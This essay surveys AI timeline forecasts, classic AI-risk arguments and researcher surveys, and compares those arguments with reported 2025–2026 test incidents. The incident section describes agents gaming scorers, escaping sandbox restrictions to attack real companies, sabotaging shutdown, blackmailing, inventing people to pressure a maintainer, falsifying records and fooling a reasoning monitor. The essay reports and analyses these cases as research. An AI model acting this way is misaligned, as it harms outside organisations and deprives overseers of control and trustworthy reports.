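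Panellists gave these dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that news reports can easily leave out. The median expert thought AGI by 2100 was only 80% likely. Combining that figure with the dates gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did, but their more recent date was slightly earlier than the experts'. The panels and definitions differ, so the size of the change means little, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect advanced AI later than the experts do.

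The panel's short-range forecasts already appear to underestimate progress, as earlier forecasts did. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task an AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, more than seven months before the end of 2026, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

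In an earlier set of questions, about a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, though later sets may be harder.

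People who keep underestimating AI progress over the next year may also be underestimating it over the next twenty-five, which is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to move the panel's date earlier. The panel's AGI has to match strong professionals in every office job, including the parts that no benchmark measures, and AI could take a long time to master the last few of those parts.

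## How well did the warnings describe what would go wrong?

By late 2026, AI systems had done most of the things that people warned about between 1960 and 2014. But they did nearly all of them in tests, and they caused much less damage than the warnings described.

### Why a harmless goal might be dangerous

Wiener's machine did harm because people gave it the wrong purpose. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless purpose could be dangerous too. His example was a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he expected it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines, copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. The argument goes roughly as follows:

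1. A goal-seeking system chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, by keeping the same goal, and by having more money, information and computing power.
3. The system will therefore tend to protect itself and gather resources, even though nobody programmed it to.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and thought that they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

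Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of winning a tournament if it keeps running and no chance if its owner switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that he will. Its overall chance of winning is 81%. If it can disable the switch without risk, the chance rises to 90%, so a robot that values only winning should disable it. The same reasoning applies to a robot that values only clean floors. But if there is a 20% chance that the owner catches the robot tampering and scraps it, tampering lowers its chance of winning to 72%, so it should leave the switch alone.

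Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in existence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used both theses to describe a catastrophe. A machine that improved itself quickly might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and then fulfil its goal in a way its makers would hate. For example, a machine whose goal was to make people smile might paralyse their faces into grins. Bostrom also pointed out that such a machine would have reason to behave well while it was weak and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win, which he called the treacherous turn. This idea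 makes his theory hard to test, because good behaviour by today's systems fits it about as well as bad behaviour does.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds that Sia would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but would have no general tendency to protect itself or gather resources. He concludes that the thesis gives only weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. If Gallow is right, the danger depends a lot on which goals a machine has, so evidence from real systems matters more than the general argument.

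### Goals pursued to the letter

Much of the best evidence comes from 2026, when several AI companies and a British government institute found that models they were testing had attacked real organisations. In most of these tests, an agent has to get into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers turn off many of the usual safeguards to find out everything the model can do.

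The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Wiener had also compared machines to literal-minded genies.

The comparison to a storybook genie fits some of the cases quite well. Anthropic found that its instructions had not specified which systems were off limits. One of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it. But when Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, whereas a genie would have ignored the clues.

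### Gamed scoring

In 1972, McCarthy made an exception for machines that learn from reward. That exception has turned out to matter, because today's models look for ways to get the reward without doing the work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest known case. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a difficult hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI intended the AI agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

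OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that cheated were mostly the ones that could not succeed honestly, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

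Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

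Training probably contributed. OpenAI found that one of the training runs that produced the main model involved had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Anthropic's evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison. Its researchers tested eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of them attacked the imitation Hugging Face. They also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to game its scoring, and it attacked in 38% of runs.

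These cases come from training and testing, and the evidence about ordinary use is more reassuring. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100.

### Self-preservation

The evidence for Omohundro's most famous prediction comes mainly from staged experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave each of 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The experimenters had given the model a reason to blackmail him and the means to do it, and had left it few other options. The result is therefore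 evidence that models can behave this way under such conditions, but little evidence of how often they would do so in a real office.

In another experiment, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs depending on the model and the wording. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were just trying to finish the job. When their instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

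That is a good reason not to attribute a fear of death to the models, but Omohundro did not predict one. He predicted that a system would resist shutdown because it could not finish its task otherwise, and DeepMind gives the same explanation. The disagreement is about how easily people can counteract this tendency. In this experiment, a clearer sentence was enough to counteract it.

Nobody has reported that the models in the 2026 incidents were trying to save themselves. In its own cases, Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. The evidence for the other drive, to acquire resources, is better. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be "instrumentally useful" to the group. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, looked for money to pay for something its plan required. The OpenAI agents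 and Mythos 5 both acted on real systems, although during tests.

### Deception

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the government, reported the most serious deception. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project in late July. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look innocent. The maintainer refused the code. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task".

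OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scorer and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated, and all of the passages were small.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own incidents, but Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have done harm when the researchers said no outside observer would see its answer. The model had also written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor accepted this claim and missed the attack, though the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

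None of this looks much like a treacherous turn, because the agents misbehaved while people could still stop them, and they wrote down their plans and doubts in English where their developers could read them. Bostrom could fairly reply that these systems were weak and careless, and that a more careful one would have left no evidence. But people who expected the first serious misbehaviour to come without warning were wrong.

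### Actions outside permitted bounds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and AISI all reported in 2026 that models being tested had acted against real outsiders. The models had to do more to reach those outsiders in some cases than in others.

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they did not try to escape from their test environment. In the other cases, someone had left the internet connected by mistake. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In May, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests run by Irregular, a firm that had also run the tests in which three of Anthropic's incidents occurred. The fictional target in the Gemini tests again had the same name as a real company (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing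 mishap*, 2026).

Google said that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and that Gemini had stopped once it determined that the companies were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

Anthropic first took a similar view but later changed it. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test set-up was mostly at fault. The models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

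By September Anthropic had run more experiments that undermined both points. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence without the history of the attack were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It called this biased reasoning, and also attributed the model's behavior to recklessness. When the researchers reran the newest model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

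The last result is also a reason for caution about Google's assessment. Three runs that ended well show that Gemini can stop, but not that it usually would.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. AISI ran its test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Some tasks contained errors that made them seem impossible to complete without unsanctioned actions, but agents also took such actions in some of the solvable versions.

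Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found only four incidents. Dividing four by 481 million would make the behaviour look too rare, because the model probably had no opportunity for it in most of those records. In a simulation designed to provoke the behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

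In every harmful run of that simulation, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Lynch and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2025. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it said it thought the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test. Newer models may care more about real harm. They may also have learned to tell themselves that the harm is not real, as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did.

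The damage was limited. Google says the three companies suffered none, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, one of Anthropic's models downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

The incidents also support Wiener's point about off switches, because in each case people could have stopped the machine if they had known what it was doing. Irregular told the companies about its tests only in late July, more than two months after Gemini's break-ins. Anthropic did not find a January incident until August. Staff at OpenAI noticed an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not understand what was happening until 19 July.

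### Runaway self-improvement

The intelligence explosion Good predicted has not happened, but AI companies now use AI in their own research. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review 9.2 million records in its search for incidents. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's incident also used AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", for much of their analysis.

Even heavy use of AI may not speed up research much. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes three-quarters as long. Researchers spend the rest of the time deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

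AI would save more time if it also chose experiments well, but that would not make a large training run finish sooner. Good's argument depended on the gains holding up, and whether they will is still unknown. Evidence should arrive soon. Anthropic thinks early 2027 is the soonest it could hand all its AI research over to machines, and OpenAI hopes to have an AI that can do a researcher's whole job by March 2028.

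| Prediction | Year | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener: a machine will pursue the purpose people state, even if they meant another | 1960 | Agents attacked real companies that nobody had put off limits | Partly right, in tests |
| Good: machines will improve themselves explosively | 1965 | Companies use AI in their research but have not fully automated it | Not so far |
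| McCarthy: a machine that learns from reward may manipulate its source | 1972 | About 1,200 agents worked together, largely to fool a scorer | Right, in training and tests |
| Vinge: a confined machine will mislead the people confining it | 1993 | An agent invented people to win over a software maintainer | Right about deception, in tests; the agent was not trying to escape |
| Omohundro: a machine will resist shutdown | 2008 | Blackmail and sabotage | Right in staged experiments only |
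| Omohundro: a machine will break into others and gather resources | 2008 | Five organisations reported actions against real outsiders | Right on a small scale, in tests |
| Bostrom: a machine may behave well until it is strong enough to win | 2014 | Weak systems misbehaved openly | Not seen, and hard to test |

### What the warnings missed

The best-known examples involve a machine that takes a request absurdly literally, such as one that paralyses people's faces into smiles when asked to make them smile. Modern systems rarely do this. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can usually work out what a person meant, even from a vague or badly worded request. Many people who worried about AI before 2015 expected this to be very hard, because they imagined programmers trying to write down human values in code.

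Bostrom had a reply to this in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a machine might well understand what its makers meant but would pursue the goal they had actually given it. A machine that understands what people want can use that understanding to help them or to deceive them, or it can ignore it.

Some of OpenAI's agents closely fit his description. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution" and continued. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, but resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go. These agents knew what people wanted of them. Others read the same messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop it, so understanding did affect their behaviour. I think this makes the problem easier to solve than it looked in 2014, because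 developers can train a system to act on what it already understands. Anthropic found that more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning, although it could not find a single root cause.

Earlier forecasters also assumed that the machine would be rational. Omohundro expected a system to correct its own reasoning errors because they would get in the way of its goal. But Mythos 5 seems to have convinced itself of a convenient belief, as people do, and OpenAI's agents spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores. A machine that misjudges its own situation is less able to carry out a long plan against people, but it may also do harm that serves no plan.

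Finally, Good wrote about the first ultraintelligent machine, and Bostrom thought that one project might well get far enough ahead to do as it liked. Instead, several companies have built systems of roughly similar ability over a number of years, which has given people some time to learn from small failures. OpenAI disclosed an incident that it called a "warning shot", and Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only because of that disclosure.

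But more companies also means more rivals, and Vinge doubted in 1993 that any of them would hold back. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the incident. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold, though some of its other research was slowly restarting.

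## When and why did AI researchers become concerned?

AI researchers first spoke up about the risks of advanced AI in large numbers in 2015, and did so much more bluntly in 2023. Their anonymous estimates of the danger changed far less. In 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a survey to the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The 29 who replied gave human-level AI an average 8% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Ten years later Katja Grace asked a much larger group a similar question, and the average answer was 9%.

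### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico meeting

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued that people might be unable to stop a very capable machine with the wrong goal. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks, and it became a bestseller. In May of that year, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had already warned in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two others that too few people were taking the subject seriously.

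Other researchers were unimpressed. Ernest Davis of New York University reviewed the book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and thought Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine decent values. He suggested specifying a list of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate them. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

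In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential risk, invited both camps to a meeting in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. The resulting open letter asked for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and said "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, whose Asilomar panel had been sceptical six years earlier.

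The letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction, and the research agenda that came with it also covered unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars. Its main effect was probably to make the subject respectable. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it distributed about $7 million among 37 research projects. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, restated the old worries as ordinary engineering problems. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees might learn to shut off its camera.

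### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The next large public statement came eight years later, on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. No leading company paused, though more than 27,000 people had signed the statement by early May, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

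On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other top AI companies. The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Someone who put the risk at 1% might well think it deserved as much attention as a pandemic.

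In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

| | January 2015: more research | March 2023: six-month pause | May 2023: extinction a global priority | October 2025: ban on superintelligence |
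|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Signatures are a poor measure of how worried somebody is. LeCun could stop signing without changing his mind, because the later statements made stronger claims. Employment can also affect who signs. Hinton still worked at Google when the pause letter appeared, and he waited until he had left to speak freely.

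### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton, who did much of the early work on training neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023. He gave his age, 75, as one reason. The other was that he had changed his mind about whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told MIT Technology Review (quoted in Fortune (2023)). Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had once thought such AI might be as much as 50 years away and now expected it in 5 to 20.

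The capability of language models was a large part of why Hinton became concerned. According to the technology site The Decoder, he changed his mind while studying the models built by Google and OpenAI. He was struck that a model with far fewer connections than a human brain could hold, by his estimate, a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. If so, the method used to train neural networks might be better than the brain's at storing knowledge in connections, the opposite of what he had long assumed.

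His other reason concerned hardware. Many copies of a digital model can run on different machines, and when one copy learns something, "all the others know it", whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully. Computer programs have had this advantage since the 1950s, but it mattered little while they had little worth sharing.

At the conference Brown describes, Hinton said the harm would come about because an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon realise that getting more control helps with almost everything else. Omohundro had published that argument 15 years earlier. Hinton therefore seems to have become concerned because he had come to believe that someone would soon build a very intelligent machine, rather than because he had met a new argument for why one would be dangerous.

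Hinton said in an interview in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* that "nobody really knows what's going to happen". He thought a halt to AI development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect one because companies and countries were competing.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, describes his change of view in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. His account is unusually useful because he had known the arguments for years before he changed his mind.

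He read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and he understood the argument that a superhuman AI might escape control. But he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, and that it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. The systems in his laboratory were not capable enough to seem threatening. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he carried on with his work.

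When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he considered the main missing ability, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He had also spent more than two years on a method of his own that might provide it. For these reasons, he revised his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

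Bengio signed the pause letter that spring. By then he was also worried that people could cheaply turn a harmless model to malicious purposes, a different danger from loss of control. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to guarantee control of an AI agent. In his case, advances in capability prompted him to revisit arguments he had earlier accepted only in the abstract.

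He also took up Hinton's point about digital hardware, from a talk Hinton gave in May, so the two men's views are not fully independent. Bengio notes that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate a person would need about 13,000 years to read out a trillion 16-bit numbers, roughly the contents of a very large language model. A fast network link, at 100 billion bits per second, would take under three minutes. (This is a little unfair to people, who pass on ideas rather than the settings of their neurons.)

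Bengio thinks he was slow to worry because researchers want to believe that their work does good, and he describes himself before 2023 as "somehow looking the other way". He told TIME it was as if somebody had revealed that he had been building a bomb all his life. This psychological explanation may account for his delay, but it doesn't show that his concern is justified, and he grants that people on both sides have biases. He seems, at least, to have become worried against his own wishes, since he wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry.

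Hinton and Bengio probably would not have changed their minds without the new capabilities, but those capabilities did not persuade everyone. LeCun, who had the same training and saw the same systems, was not alarmed.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Most researchers did not go through anything so dramatic. In each of her surveys, Grace asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would some day exist, and then to say how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 5% in 2022 and 5% in 2023. In the two later surveys she also asked directly about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. Grace and colleagues report these results:

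| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result of human-level AI | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

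The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. On the first question, the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same 14 months, Hinton and Bengio became alarmed and researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI much earlier, but the typical researcher's estimate of the danger stayed the same or fell slightly.

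These results are compatible. The first question assumes that the AI exists, and the next two have no deadline, so a researcher who comes to expect the AI sooner has no reason to change those answers, though she may feel that the problem is more urgent. The question with a deadline would track this best, but Grace first asked it in 2023. She ran another round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

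The share of researchers who want society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks is a better sign of urgency. It rose from just under half in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT. Support for slowing AI progress was much weaker. Seven months after the pause letter, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would.

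### How much depends on the question

In the table, the median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, but only 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. Loss of control is just one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than the broader outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but mentioning a vivid cause seems to have raised the estimates.

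Other changes in wording can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their answers might vary less with wording. Still, people give 5% when they mean "unlikely but not absurd", so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

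The results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. Grace has fairly good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts cannot explain that figure. We still don't know the views of the 85% who did not reply.

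A self-selected audience gave quite different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted Grace's question about AI advances. The median answer before the event was around 50%.

A larger survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 completed surveys from the summer of 2024. AI researchers were asked to name the one thing that most worried them, and only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% of researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks.

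O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace treats researchers as prophets, and that asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. That is a fair criticism of how people use the 5% figure. But their own question measures something else, since a person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction some day and still worry most about fake news this year. A further 4% of answers were about alignment and control, which many people would count as worry about extinction.

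The response rate was also lower than Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 surveys from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%.

More recent estimates suggest that experts think the danger depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 2% if AI progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI was a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matched or beat the best people at both mental and physical work. If experts come to expect rapid progress, their overall estimates should rise even without new arguments for concern.

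### Does knowledge cause concern?

People who worry about AI often say that sceptics have not read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The survey asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, and whether they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

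The least concerned people were the least familiar with the ideas. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Many respondents knew little about AI safety, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

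The connection is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Even some of that may come from a handful of people. Field recruited safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge, and judging by the percentages, there were only seven or eight of them. They knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than the other participants, as one would expect of people who had chosen to work on safety.

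The result doesn't establish that knowledge causes concern, because concern can also lead people to learn more. Someone who is already worried will look for books on the subject and pick up its terms, while someone who finds the idea silly will not. The influence can also go in both directions in one person. Bengio read Russell's book and stayed calm, but he became worried because of ChatGPT, then read much more and became more worried.

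Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four passages chosen at random: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's article of 2000, an extract from "Situational Awareness", or a news story that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and people learn little about a subject from reading for under five minutes.

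Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Although 43% thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

### Money, fellowships, forums and prizes

Funding and training programmes, as well as argument, helped the worried minority grow. From 2015 the largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre under Russell at Berkeley, and $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Fellowships such as MATS pay newcomers for several months and pair them with established safety researchers. In 2022 the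 careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. In 2025 Stephen McAleese used a different method and estimated about 1,100, which is still few compared with the roughly 20,000 authors Grace contacted in 2023.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from a charity that ranks it among the world's biggest problems, win a fellowship from the charity's donors, and write a paper that cites the forum. A few years later she might judge one of the prize competitions. A shared assumption can go unchallenged in this process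 even if everyone involved is honest.

Defenders reply that the community argues about almost everything, including whether the chance of disaster is nearer 1% or 99%, and that it pays people to disagree. In 2022 the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk in either direction. FTX collapsed before anyone could win, but Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year. Most fields do worse than this, but the judges came from the community or were close to it, and a debate over whether the chance is 1% or 99% still leaves out people who think the question makes no sense.

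Grace found that researchers with little interest in the subject also gave a median of 5%, which is probably the best answer to the charge of groupthink. Groupthink among a few hundred people cannot easily explain that result, though it could explain why some insiders give numbers ten times as high.

Outside checks would help, but they may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and there was no comparison with other AI papers. Also, a new paper can't cite a replication if nobody has had time to do one.

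### The researchers who remain unconvinced

Some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to dangerous AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the AAAI, the association that commissioned the 2009 panel. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level ability. If they are right, the success of chatbots is weak evidence of when such AI will arrive. Hinton and Bengio drew the opposite conclusion from the same systems. One of Field's respondents added that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own, the same argument Samuel made in reply to Wiener.

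Others accept that powerful AI may come soon but think talk of extinction distracts from the harm people already do with weaker systems. In Grace's 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered the question thought public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

LeCun has given the fullest reasons for expecting humans to stay in control of AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into chains of premises. In their reconstruction, LeCun argues that engineers will develop AI gradually and correct faults as they go. If someone uses an AI to manipulate people, he expects the targets' own AI assistants to filter out the attempts, much as email programs filter spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast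 for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

They compared him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. The two men agree on what AI can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling AI permanently would require extremely complex software that never has a serious bug, and that people would get no second chance if it did.

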